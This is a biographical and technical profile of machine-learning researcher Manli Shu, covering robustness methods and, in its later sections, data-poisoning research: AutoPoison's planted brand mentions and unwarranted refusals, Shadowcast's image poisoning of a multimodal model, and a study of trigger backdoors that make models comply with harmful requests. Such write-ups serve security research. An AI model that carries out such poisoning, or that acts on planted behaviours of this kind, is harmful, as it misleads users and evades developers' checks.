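# Manli Shu: Career and Research from the University of Maryland to Salesforce

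## Education, internships and jobs

Manli Shu is a machine-learning researcher who works on the reliability and security of AI models, and on models that handle images and text together. Shu earned a PhD in computer science at the University of Maryland, College Park, under Tom Goldstein. Shu did research internships at NVIDIA, Salesforce and Google during the PhD, and joined Salesforce's AI research group in January 2024. A third-party profile lists Shu at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, from June 2025.

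Most of Shu's doctoral work is about how trained models fail. Some failures are accidental, such as those caused by bad weather in front of a car's camera. Others occur because an attacker has tampered with the training data. At Salesforce, Shu's focus shifted to building models, especially ones that answer questions about images.

### The ideas behind the research

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. The training program gives the model an example, such as a photograph labeled "dog", and uses a formula called the loss to express the error in the model's output as a single number. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, η is a small step size, and the gradient ∇L(θ) is how fast the loss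 rises as each parameter increases. After enough steps, the model has usually picked up patterns that carry over to new inputs. Nobody writes those patterns down, so it can be hard to tell what the model has learned.

A researcher can also keep the parameters fixed and use the same gradient to change the input in the direction that raises the loss. This produces a picture that the model is more likely to get wrong. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered in this way so that it becomes more robust to such changes.

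Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most people start with one that somebody else has trained. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a language model to follow requests, using examples that pair an instruction (sometimes with a text to work on) with a good response. Before this step, a language model mostly continues whatever text it gets, and may well answer a question with more questions. Post-training is the wider term for all training after the first, large-scale stage.

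Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can make a model perform badly even if it does well on data like its training data. In the dissertation, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Shu gives several natural causes: changes in the surroundings, concepts that are new to the model, and differences in how the data is collected. For example, a driving model trained on clear daytime footage may steer badly at night or when the camera is noisy.

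Vision-language models relate images to text. The best-known example in Shu's papers is CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. To sort photographs of dogs by breed, a user writes one caption per breed and picks the one that scores highest for each photograph. CLIP does this zero-shot, meaning without training on examples of the task, such as labelled photographs of dogs. Shu points to earlier research in which models fine-tuned on labelled photographs lost some of their ability to handle unfamiliar data. In 2023 Shu still described adapting the models without this loss as an open problem. Unlike CLIP, a large multimodal model is a language model that also takes images or video as input and answers in text.

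Data poisoning means planting altered examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The poison ratio is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, so a ratio of 0.05 means one example in twenty. A traditional attack might make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Shu argues that a poisoned language model can do more damage because the attacker can influence what it writes to people.

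### Hefei and Maryland

Shu's online CV lists a bachelor of engineering in information security from the University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, from September 2015 to July 2019. It also lists an exchange term in electrical engineering at National Tsing Hua University in Hsinchu, Taiwan, from February to June 2017.

Shu began the Maryland PhD in September 2019, and the first papers came out the next year. The dblp bibliography page *Manli Shu* has four entries for 2020, covering three pieces of work. One is a conference paper on attacks against models that reuse another model's training. Its eight authors are listed alphabetically, so Shu's sixth place doesn't indicate Shu's share of the work. Another, with Shu fourth of six authors, is about compressing neural networks without their original training data. Shu led the third, a preprint on training image models against deliberately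 shifted internal statistics. It appeared under a new title in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

Micah Goldblum and Zuxuan Wu are co-authors on that preprint. In the dissertation's acknowledgments, Shu thanks them for help with writing and submitting "my first research paper", which is probably the same preprint.

### The internships

Shu was a remote research intern at NVIDIA from January to May 2022, working on test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts a vision-language model's text prompt for each image it classifies. Shu then interned at Salesforce in Palo Alto from June to November 2022, working on detecting objects in 3D scenes, especially small ones.

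Shu worked on face anti-spoofing during an internship at Google in Mountain View from June to November 2023. Face recognition systems have to tell a live person at the camera from a printed photo, a video on a screen or a mask. Developers usually train a detector with supervised learning on labelled examples of real and faked faces. These detectors are vulnerable to distribution shift, because a forger can always come up with a kind of fake that was missing from the training set.

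Shu tried a text-to-image diffusion model instead. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and it can produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by a written description. Using an image generator to judge whether a face is real is slightly unusual, but a model that can draw what a caption describes must contain some information about how captions and pictures go together. Shu reports zero-shot performance "comparable to supervised baselines", and the diffusion model also produces pictures that help explain its decisions.

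This would be a strong result if it held across many kinds of fake, but so far the only source for it is Shu's own short description. The CV gives no accuracy figures and names no datasets, and dblp, whose list runs to December 2025, has no paper by Shu on the subject.

### The doctorate and its dates

Sources differ slightly on when Shu finished the PhD, though the work itself dates from 2023. The news list on Shu's homepage puts the defence in November 2023, the month the Google internship ended. The CV gives December 2023 as the end of the PhD, and the dissertation is dated 2023. But the homepage's introduction gives 2024 as the year Shu obtained the degree. This may be because the university's repository, which lists 2023 as the dissertation's year of issue, put the text online on 26 June 2024. It is unclear whether the homepage refers to that date or to some formality early in 2024.

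Goldstein chaired the examining committee. The other members were Wojciech Czaja, Furong Huang, Tianyi Zhou and Cody Buntain.

Shu divides the dissertation into three parts, on reliability under distribution shift, interpretability and data security. The reliability part has three chapters. Two develop forms of adversarial training for image models, one altering the images and the other altering the model's internal representation of them, and the remaining chapter covers test-time prompt tuning. The interpretability part has one chapter, on parameter saliency, a way to find which parts of a network contribute most to a mistake. The data-security chapter presents AutoPoison, a method for poisoning instruction-tuning data. Shu distinguishes security from reliability by the presence of an adversary. The reliability chapters deal mainly with natural causes of failure, even where they use the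 mathematics of attacks to prepare for them.

Each of the five research chapters corresponds to a conference paper from 2021 to 2023. Shu is first author of four and shares first authorship of the saliency paper with Roman Levin and Eitan Borgnia.

### Collaborators

Goldstein co-authored all the Maryland papers. Goldblum is the next most frequent of Shu's close collaborators there, with seven papers in dblp's list. Three of these are the 2021 NeurIPS paper that Shu led, the saliency paper, and a 2022 paper relating contrastive learning and meta-learning, two ways of learning from few labels. Shu and Renkun Ni are joint first authors of the 2022 paper. Shu is a middle author on the other four: a visual study of what vision transformers (a common type of image model) learn, a large comparison of pretrained vision models, a study of watermarks for text written by language models, and a method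 for testing language models without labelled data.

Jonas Geiping began working with the group when it turned to language models. Geiping co-authored AutoPoison, which Shu led, and the watermark and testing papers just mentioned. Geiping also led a 2024 paper on attacks that coerce language models into unwanted behaviour, with Shu third of six authors. Both worked on software for training language models on supercomputers, with Shu ninth of twelve authors.

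Furong Huang, a member of the committee, also co-authored the saliency paper and is the last-named author of Shadowcast, a 2024 paper on poisoning vision-language models. Shu is the third of its eight authors.

Shu co-wrote only two papers with Chaowei Xiao, but both are among the five that the dissertation is based on. One is the paper on test-time prompt tuning, which lists Xiao as last author, and the other is AutoPoison. In the acknowledgments, Shu calls Xiao a mentor "during and after my internships" and a "second advisor".

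### Salesforce, and a reported move to Google DeepMind

Shu returned to Salesforce in January 2024 as an applied scientist in AI research. Le Xue, Juan Carlos Niebles and Ran Xu, all co-authors on the 2022 internship project, also co-wrote the main Salesforce papers that followed. Shu's main research project was xGen-MM, also called BLIP-3, a family of open large multimodal models. Shu co-led the project's post-training and shares first authorship of its report with Xue.

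Shu also did product work for Tableau, Salesforce's software for analysing data and drawing charts. The task was to have a language model write chart-making code from a user's request. Shu lists coordinating with the data-labelling team, selecting in-house examples for fine-tuning, designing and running human evaluations, and analysing errors based on feedback from real users. None of the published papers covers this work.

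Shu's current employer is less certain. According to Humantic AI's profile *Manli Shu*, Shu left Salesforce in June 2025 and joined Google DeepMind the same month as a research scientist, focusing on multimodal understanding in Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Humantic AI compiles profiles of professionals for salespeople. Shu's own CV and homepage, both undated, list Salesforce as the current employer.

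Shu's move to Google DeepMind is likely, but the only source for it is a second-hand profile from Humantic AI. The profile matches Shu's CV to the month on all three internships and on the start at Salesforce, which suggests that its career dates come from a decent source. Shu's own pages count against the move, but they look out of date. The newest item on the homepage is from August 2024, and the same page still describes a NeurIPS 2023 paper as "to appear". The newest publications on the CV are from 2024. The latest entries in dblp do not settle the question, because they are two preprints with Maryland colleagues from February 2025, before the reported change of job.

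## Doctoral work on reliable and explainable vision models

### Adversarial data augmentation

The earliest method in the dissertation is for cars that steer by camera, using a neural network that takes one photograph of the road and outputs a steering angle. Researchers usually prepare such networks for distribution shift through data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. In *Adversarial Differentiable Data Augmentation for Autonomous Systems*, Shu, Shen and colleagues (2021) looked for the alterations that most reduced the network's performance and trained it on those. Shu is the first of the paper's four authors.

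The method uses eight alterations: blur, noise, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation or brightness. A single number, α, sets the strength of each. To shift red, for example, the program multiplies the red channel by 1 + α, so α = 0.3 makes the red 30% stronger. All eight operations are differentiable, which means the program can calculate how the loss changes as α changes. Training then solves a problem with two levels:

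min over θ of the average of [ max over |α| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(T_α(x)), y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y the correct steering angle, T_α the alteration and f_θ the network with parameters θ. The inner search starts at α = 0 and takes three to five steps in the direction that raises the loss, staying within the limit ε. The network then takes one training step on the altered photographs, and the program moves on to the next alteration. Ordinary adversarial training changes every pixel separately, usually by amounts too small to notice. This search adjusts only α, and it produces pictures that a bad lens or a sunset might produce.

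In the dissertation, Shu reports tests on three sets of real driving footage, with about 10,000 training images from each. One comparison model was trained without augmentation, and another with the same eight alterations at random strengths. Some tests used eight corruptions that none of the models had trained on, including simulated snow, fog and motion blur.

| Driving dataset | Accuracy on original photos: no augmentation | Random strengths | Worst-case strengths | Error on new corruptions: random | Worst-case |
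|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDD | 72.3 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 63.5 | 61.7 |
| SullyChen | 89.1 | 91.0 | 92.4 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| A2D2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 57.3 | 48.4 |

Accuracy is the percentage of predictions within a given tolerance of the recorded angle, averaged over six tolerances. Error scores are relative to the model without augmentation, which scores 100, and lower is better.

The worst-case search performs best in every comparison, but most of the benefit comes from using alterations at all. Random strengths alone account for 83% to 95% of the drop in error on new corruptions. The results table doesn't report variation across repeated runs, so the narrow gap on HDD is hard to interpret. In *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, Blaas and colleagues (2021) similarly found that random augmentation was still competitive with an optimal adversarial approach for image classifiers.

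The search also takes a lot of computation. With five search steps and one training step for each of eight alterations, a batch of photographs takes 48 gradient calculations, where ordinary training takes one. The extra computation happens only during training, so the finished network runs at its normal speed. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, by Shen, Zheng and colleagues, tackled the same task without using gradients for the search. Shu was third of its six authors.

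Both sets of steering scores in the table compare predicted angles with recorded ones. They don't show how a moving car would behave as small errors add up.

### Adversarial batch normalization

Researchers have to choose the alterations in advance, and no list of blurs and colour shifts covers every way an image can vary. Shu's next method makes the worst-case change inside the network instead.

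An image network of the kind used here consists of layers of filters. Each filter responds to some pattern, such as an edge or a texture, and produces a map of where in the image the pattern appears. Earlier research had found that the mean and variance of these maps carry much of a picture's style. Changing them can turn a photograph into something like a painting while leaving the objects in place. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2021), with Shu as first author, describes a layer called adversarial batch normalization, or AdvBN, that looks for the most damaging mean and variance. If f is a filter's map and μ its mean, the layer replaces f with

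f′ = δ_σ (f − μ) + δ_μ μ

and picks the multipliers δ_σ and δ_μ that raise the loss most, within a distance ε of 1. Suppose a map has a mean of 2. With δ_μ = 1.5 and δ_σ = 0.5, a response of 3 becomes 0.5 × (3 − 2) + 1.5 × 2 = 3.5. The average has gone up by half and the contrast has halved. To see what such changes mean, Shu, Wu and colleagues used a second network to turn the altered maps back into pictures. A zebra lost its stripes and a dog's fur went smooth.

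They started with ResNet-50, a common image classifier that had already been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They inserted the layer fairly early in the network and fine-tuned everything after it on both normal and altered maps. They then tested the model under distribution shift, using four altered versions of ImageNet. AugMix, in the last two columns, is a strong augmentation method that alters the images themselves.

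| Test set | Standard training | Adversarial training on pixels | AdvBN | AugMix | AugMix + AdvBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photos (error, lower is better) | 76.7 | 73.7 | 72.7 | 68.4 | 64.6 |
| Instagram filters (% correct) | 67.2 | 68.2 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| Sketches (% correct) | 24.1 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 28.5 | 28.7 |
| Painting styles (% correct) | 7.4 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 13.6 |

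AdvBN improves on standard training in all four tests, but AugMix alone does better than AdvBN alone in three of them. The case for using AdvBN is therefore strongest when it is combined with other methods. Even the best combination in this table gets only about one in seven painted-style pictures right.

The sketch and painting scores also depend on which normalization statistics are used at test time. The fine-tuned network keeps a main set for unaltered maps and an auxiliary set for altered ones. Shu, Wu and colleagues chose between them by checking how far a standard model's accuracy fell on each test set, which requires labelled examples from that test set. With the main statistics, AdvBN scores 26.4 on sketches and 9.0 on painting styles. Both scores still beat standard training, but the painting score is no better than that of adversarial training on pixels.

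The method also improved segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a scene as road, car, building and so on. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. A network trained on simulated city streets in spring scored 49.7 on the same streets at night, and 55.4 after AdvBN. On a highway at night, its score rose from 16.9 to 25.9, which is still low.

Fine-tuning took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 76.1% to 77.0%, but Shu, Wu and colleagues warn that AdvBN may lower performance on ordinary data in some cases.

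### Test-time prompt tuning

Both of those methods prepare a network for problems before it is used, whereas test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adapts to each image as it arrives. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) developed TPT for CLIP during Shu's NVIDIA internship and described it in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, with Shu as first author.

In CLIP's captions, such as "a photo of a dog", the words before the class name are the prompt, and their wording affects the result. Inside the model, each word is a list of numbers, so a program can adjust the prompt by gradient descent without changing CLIP itself. The adjusted numbers need not match any real words. Earlier methods, such as one called CoOp, tuned the prompt on labelled photographs. TPT has only the one test image and no label, and works as follows:

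1. Make 63 random crops of the image, which gives 64 views with the original.
2. Have CLIP predict the class of each view, starting from the prompt "a photo of a".
3. Keep the most confident tenth of the predictions.
4. Average them.
5. Adjust the prompt by one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average.
6. Classify the original image with the new prompt.

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. It is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when every class is equally likely. If M is the number of views kept and pₖ(view; v) the probability of class k for a view under prompt v, TPT minimises

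H(v) = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ, where qₖ = (1/M) Σ pₖ(view; v) over the views kept.

Take a photograph of a dog in long grass, with three possible classes and only four views. The numbers are invented.

| View | Dog | Fox | Cat | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| Crop of the head | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| Crop of the body | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Crop of the grass | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 |

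CLIP first classifies the whole photo as "fox". Keeping only the two most confident views, the head and the body, gives average probabilities of 0.70 for dog, 0.225 for fox and 0.075 for cat, with an entropy of 0.78. A gradient step on the prompt might change these to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, lowering the entropy to 0.61. CLIP then uses the new prompt to classify the whole photo, and may now rank "dog" above "fox".

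Averaging the predictions before measuring entropy matters because two views can each be confident about different classes. Their average is then spread out, so the entropy falls only if the views come to agree. But the formula does not use the right answer, so if the two confident crops had favoured "fox", the same step would have made the mistake worse.

Shu's CV from the second half of 2022 lists a 5.6% gain in accuracy under distribution shift, without naming a model or a test. The paper's headline figure is 3.6%. Both figures are in percentage points and match averages over four shifted versions of ImageNet for the CLIP model ViT-B/16. The four sets are newly collected photographs, photographs that are hard for standard classifiers, artistic renditions and sketches.

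| Method | Labelled ImageNet photos? | Average accuracy (%) | Gain over CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, "a photo of a" | No | 57.2 | |
| CLIP, 80 handwritten prompts | No | 59.4 | 2.2 |
| CoOp | Yes | 59.3 | 2.1 |
| TPT | No | 60.8 | 3.6 |
| TPT + CoOp | Yes | 62.8 | 5.6 |

The figure on the CV matches only the last row, where TPT starts from a prompt that CoOp has already tuned on 16 labelled photographs per category. The correct gain for TPT alone is therefore 3.6. With RN50, a smaller CLIP model, the gain is 3.2.

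The average also combines very different results. TPT adds 6.9 points on the hard photographs but only 1.9 on sketches. On sketches and artistic renditions, the 80 handwritten prompts, which involve no tuning, do slightly better than TPT.

Shu, Nie and colleagues also tested TPT on ten more specialised datasets, including flowers, aircraft and satellite images. TPT raised ViT-B/16's average accuracy from 63.6% to 65.1%, compared with 64.6% for CoCoOp, a successor to CoOp trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. When they repeated the comparison with three random seeds, CoCoOp averaged 65.2% and TPT 64.7%. The two methods therefore performed about equally well, although TPT uses no labels.

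In another test, the task was to decide whether a picture shows the same activity, such as riding a bike, as a small set of examples. TPT tuned the prompt on the labelled examples that come with each question and reached 66.6% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for the best earlier method.

TPT requires extra computation for every image. In the paper's timings, CLIP takes 0.10 seconds per iteration with a fixed prompt and 0.25 with TPT. TPT also uses more memory because it processes 64 views and calculates gradients. With only eight views, the smaller model still gained more than two points.

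### Test-time adaptation since 2022

TPT's scores were strong for 2022, but later methods have surpassed them, and many of these try to avoid tuning a prompt for every image. *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024) still uses the altered views but does no prompt tuning. Its method finds the point around which CLIP's internal representations of the views cluster, and it beats test-time prompt tuning while running much faster. *Efficient Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the prompt once to a set of classes instead of once per image. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports 25 times faster inference and 30 times lower memory use for this method.

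TPT also retains nothing it learned from earlier images. Zhang, Stepputtis and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Dual Prototype Evolving for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models* and proposed a method that accumulates knowledge as it processes test images. In 2025, Dastmalchi, An and Cheraghian, in *ETTA*, described methods that store information from earlier test images, without training, as the preferred choice for efficiency. Their own method tries to overcome the limited size of that store. *Just Shift It*, also from 2025, still learns from a single image, but it shifts CLIP's stored representation of each class instead of changing the prompt, which takes much less memory and computation.

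Other researchers have kept prompt tuning and worked on its weaknesses. TPT needs the model's gradients, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't usually provide. Meng, Cui and colleagues address that case in *Black-Box Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses confident mistakes like the one in the fox example. According to this paper, tuning on unlabelled test data alone can bias the prompt and produce overconfident wrong answers. Its method gives more weight to reliable predictions and keeps the image and text sides of the model consistent, and it beat the comparison methods across 15 datasets. Researchers still adapt models to unlabelled test images, but minimising entropy on one image at a time now looks like a starting point that needs correcting.

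### Parameter-space saliency

The remaining method is for studying a model's mistakes. A conventional saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect a model's output. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding the parts of the network involved in an error. Shu is one of three joint first authors, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2022.

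The method takes an image and its correct label, and computes the gradient of the loss for every parameter. Averaging the sizes of the gradients within each filter k gives a value sₖ. Early filters tend to have large values for almost any image, so the method compares each filter with its own usual behaviour:

scoreₖ = (sₖ − μₖ) / σₖ

where μₖ and σₖ are the filter's mean and standard deviation over a set of images held out from training. Say a filter usually has a value of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If it reaches 0.04 on some image, its score is 4. An early filter at 0.10 that is usually at 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.02, scores only 0.5, even though its raw value is higher. Because the calculation needs the correct label, it can help explain a known error but can't warn of a new one.

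To test the ranking, Levin and colleagues took each ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 misclassified and switched off the network's top-ranked filters by setting their weights to zero. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most errors, 12%. Switching off the top 100 cut the network's confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. This is good evidence that the ranking finds filters that affect the error, but weaker evidence that those filters are faulty, because switching off the top filters also lowers confidence on images that the network classifies correctly.

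For each of more than 10,000 misclassified images, they also took one training step on that image alone, changing only the highest-ranked filters. Updating 150 filters, about 0.6% of the network, corrected as many of these images as updating the whole network. They then looked at other misclassified images with similar filter scores, taken from a separately collected dataset. Retraining the top filters on one image fixed more of these related errors than retraining random or low-ranked filters. Levin and colleagues scaled the steps to the same size, since the top filters would otherwise have changed more and had an unfair advantage.

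Images with similar scores often share a recognisable problem. In one group, the network confused beagles and basset hounds with each other. The breeds differ mainly in leg length, and the photographs either were taken from a high angle or don't show the legs.

The method can also trace the top filters back to pixels. In one case, ResNet-50 labelled a great white shark as a killer whale, and the pixels that most affected the top ten filters included a seal and a boat. Covering the seal alone did not correct the label, but covering all the most salient areas did. Levin and colleagues then pasted the seal and boat into 40 other shark photographs, and the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. They suggest that the network associated sea animals near man-made structures with killer whales, which often appear beside such structures in ImageNet.

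The tests are mostly on image classifiers, with only a few preliminary examples from a language model. Levin and colleagues call the visual explanations approximations and warn against "a false sense of security". Retraining the top-ranked filters also introduced new errors, so they present retraining as a way to check the ranking and leave repairing models with it to future work.

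## Research on poisoned training data and text watermarks

### AutoPoison

Shu's last doctoral project deals with models that someone has deliberately caused to misbehave. Instruction tuning is open to such attacks because it can work with roughly 10,000 conversations, far less data than the first stage of training. A modest number of bad examples can therefore matter. Some of the datasets also come from crowdsourcing projects that volunteers can join anonymously. Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied what such a volunteer could do in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, which lists Shu first among its six authors.

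The attacker in the paper can add examples to the training data but can't see the model or influence how its owner trains it. The added examples must also be grammatical, sensible answers to their instructions, so that a person checking the data has no obvious reason to remove them. The attacker aims to give the model a lasting behavior that ordinary users will encounter. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) described a different attack, which takes effect when a chosen trigger phrase appears in the input.

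The method, AutoPoison, uses a second language model, GPT-3.5-turbo in most of the experiments, to write the altered answers. The attacker asks this model to answer ordinary instructions in a way that shows the desired habit, then pairs each answer with the original instruction, so the finished example doesn't include the attacker's request. Language models also tend to assign a high probability to text that another language model wrote, which makes it easier to teach the habit without harming the poisoned model's fluency.

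Shu, Wang and colleagues tried to use altered training data to make language models mention McDonald's or refuse harmless requests with a plausible excuse. They fine-tuned three models from the open OPT family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, on 52,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4. They randomly drew a pool of 5,200 examples from this training set and altered 520 to 5,200 of them, or 1% to 10% of the full set. The rest of the pool kept its original answers, so the training set stayed the same size.

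For comparison, they tried a cruder attack that either inserts the brand at a random point in the original answer or replaces every answer with the same refusal. They tested the models on about 15,000 instructions from a separate human-written dataset.

As the poison ratio rose, the models mentioned McDonald's more often, and the larger OPT models were more susceptible. The paper shows the rates in a graph, without exact figures. In one example of how naturally the brand can fit in, a model asked for famous Swedish companies listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea.

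For the other habit, refusing requests, the researchers counted only refusals that gave a reason. The middle-sized model learned this fastest. One poisoned model declined to name the largest US state on the grounds that it had no "real-time information". The stock refusals worked badly by this measure because they give no specific reason for a model to learn from.

Larger models are not always easier to poison. When up to 5% of the training data was poisoned, Llama-2-7B resisted the brand attack better than the older Llama-7B and OPT-6.7B, which are about the same size. The attack also worked with other content. Of the four items tested, a made-up brand had the strongest effect. A model trained on examples containing a YouTube link reproduced the link exactly, sometimes presenting it as a recipe.

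### Text quality and benchmark scores

The researchers checked whether the altered answers looked unusual. One of their measures, perplexity, is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, predicting each token was as hard as choosing among four equally likely tokens. Coherence measures how close an answer is in meaning to its instruction, and MAUVE measures how closely a whole set of answers resembles the original set.

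| Training answers | Perplexity | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Brand, crude insertion | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Brand, AutoPoison | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Refusal, stock reply | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Refusal, AutoPoison | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

AutoPoison's refusals are on average easier to predict than the original answers, so a filter that removes clumsy text would tend to keep them. Its brand answers score worse than the originals on all three measures but still read much more smoothly than the crude insertions.

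Filtering by helpfulness might catch more of the refusals. The researchers had GPT-4 score answers out of ten on questions from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. Normal answers averaged 8.07, brand answers 7.95 and AutoPoison refusals 4.36. A strict cut-off would remove few of the brand answers, and because scores varied widely within each group, it would also remove some good answers.

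They then ran standard tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. TruthfulQA tests whether a model can identify true statements, and MMLU covers general knowledge in 57 subjects. The poisoned models in this table had a poisoning ratio of 10%.

| Test | Clean model | Brand habit | Refusal habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, stricter score (%) | 25.2 | 26.3 | 25.6 |
| MMLU (%) | 25.39 | 25.36 | 25.36 |
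| MT-Bench, GPT-4's marks out of 10 | 2.03 | 2.14 | 2.14 |

None of these differences is larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Part of the reason is that the TruthfulQA and MMLU scores come from multiple-choice questions, which give a model little chance to mention a brand or refuse a request. MT-Bench asks for free-form answers, but its scores measure general quality, and an answer can mention a hamburger chain and still be useful.

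The scores are weaker evidence that the attack does no other damage. MMLU questions have four options, and the clean model does no better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Its MT-Bench score is also close to the bottom of the scale. The model trained to refuse harmless requests scored slightly higher than the clean one, which suggests that the test can't measure much at this level. It would be more convincing to poison a model that does well on these benchmarks and check whether its scores fall.

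The largest models in the paper have about 7 billion parameters, and the experiments end with instruction tuning, so they don't show whether the habits would survive the further post-training that commercial models usually get. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, overstates the result when it describes AutoPoison as evading standard defences. Shu, Wang and colleagues didn't test defences. They measured how natural the poisoned data looked and left methods for filtering it to future work.

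### Stated views on data security

The paper discusses broader impact mainly for language models that replace search engines. An attacker could alter fine-tuning data to send users to a particular website, as a new form of search engine optimisation. The same technique could introduce malicious code in a model that writes code. Shu, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend trusted data sources, and hope that publishing the attack will speed up work on cleaning data. They also mention that a model's owner could use the method to put advertising into answers.

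In the dissertation, Shu treats this weakness as a problem for a model's integrity and trustworthiness as well as its security, because the attacker can choose which behaviour to plant. Shu also worries about false information from language models in general, since people ask them questions much as they would use a search engine. Shu concludes that data quality matters for responsible deployment and that developers need more comprehensive evaluations. The benchmark table supports the second conclusion, because a developer who relied on those scores would have no reason to suspect either attack.

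Shu's other work on attacks includes *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, a co-authored workshop paper.

### Shadowcast

The AutoPoison paper describes its altered examples as hard to detect by inspection, but *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) says that people can identify poisoned text simply by reading it. Shu is an author of both papers. Both claims can be true, since one answer that mentions McDonald's looks innocent, while someone who read enough of the 520 answers would probably notice a pattern.

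Shadowcast hides the change in images instead. It targets large multimodal models, which the paper calls vision-language models. In one test, the attacker tries to make a model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. Each poisoned example pairs a photograph of Biden with a matching description. The attacker changes the photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the model's image-processing part represents the picture much as it would a photograph of Trump. Training then links that representation to text about Biden.

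The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean image-text pairs and up to 200 poisoned ones. With 30 poisoned pairs, the Trump attack and a similar one on dashboard warning lights both succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, the model misidentified Trump as Biden in over 95% of new photographs and mistook a check-engine light for a low-fuel light over 80% of the time. Its scores on two standard image question-answering tests were similar to a clean model's.

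Two further attacks aimed at persuasion. One tried to make the model describe junk food as healthy, and the other to make it present video games as good for physical health. Even without poisoning, the model presented video games this way for about half of the test images.

Shadowcast usually still worked, though less well, when Xu and colleagues prepared the images with a different model from the one they attacked. It also worked after ordinary JPEG compression in three of the four tasks. Both Shadowcast and AutoPoison left defences to later research.

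### Share or number of poisoned examples

AutoPoison and Shadowcast each used a training set of roughly fixed size, so the share and the number of poisoned examples rose together. The distinction matters for larger datasets. If an attack's success depends on the share, an attacker who needs 520 poisoned examples in a set of 52,000 would need 52,000 in a set of 5.2 million. If it depends on the number, 520 would still be enough, and adding clean data would give little protection.

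In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this on a much larger scale. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

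They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. With the number of poisoned examples held fixed, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate. This is strong evidence that the proportion of poisoned data alone is a poor measure of the danger from attacks with a trigger.

It may not apply to AutoPoison, which has no trigger. A language model learns how likely each response is for a given prompt. When an attack uses a rare trigger, nearly every training example that contains it shows the planted behaviour, however much clean data the developer adds. Without a trigger, adding clean data reduces the share of examples that mention the brand. The same 520 examples make up 1% of 52,000 but 0.01% of 5.2 million, so a model that imitates its data closely would mention the brand less often.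 Settling the question would require repeating the AutoPoison experiment with the same 520 examples and far more clean data. Shadowcast is probably closer to the trigger case, since pictures of its chosen subject work much like a trigger.

In its summary of the 2025 study, Anthropic limits the main finding to simple backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) with low-stakes effects. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive realistic post-training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023) reported less encouraging results for further training, but found that training on human feedback and showing the model clean examples might help. Souly and colleagues recommend more research on filtering data before training and on searching trained models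 for backdoors.

### Text watermarks

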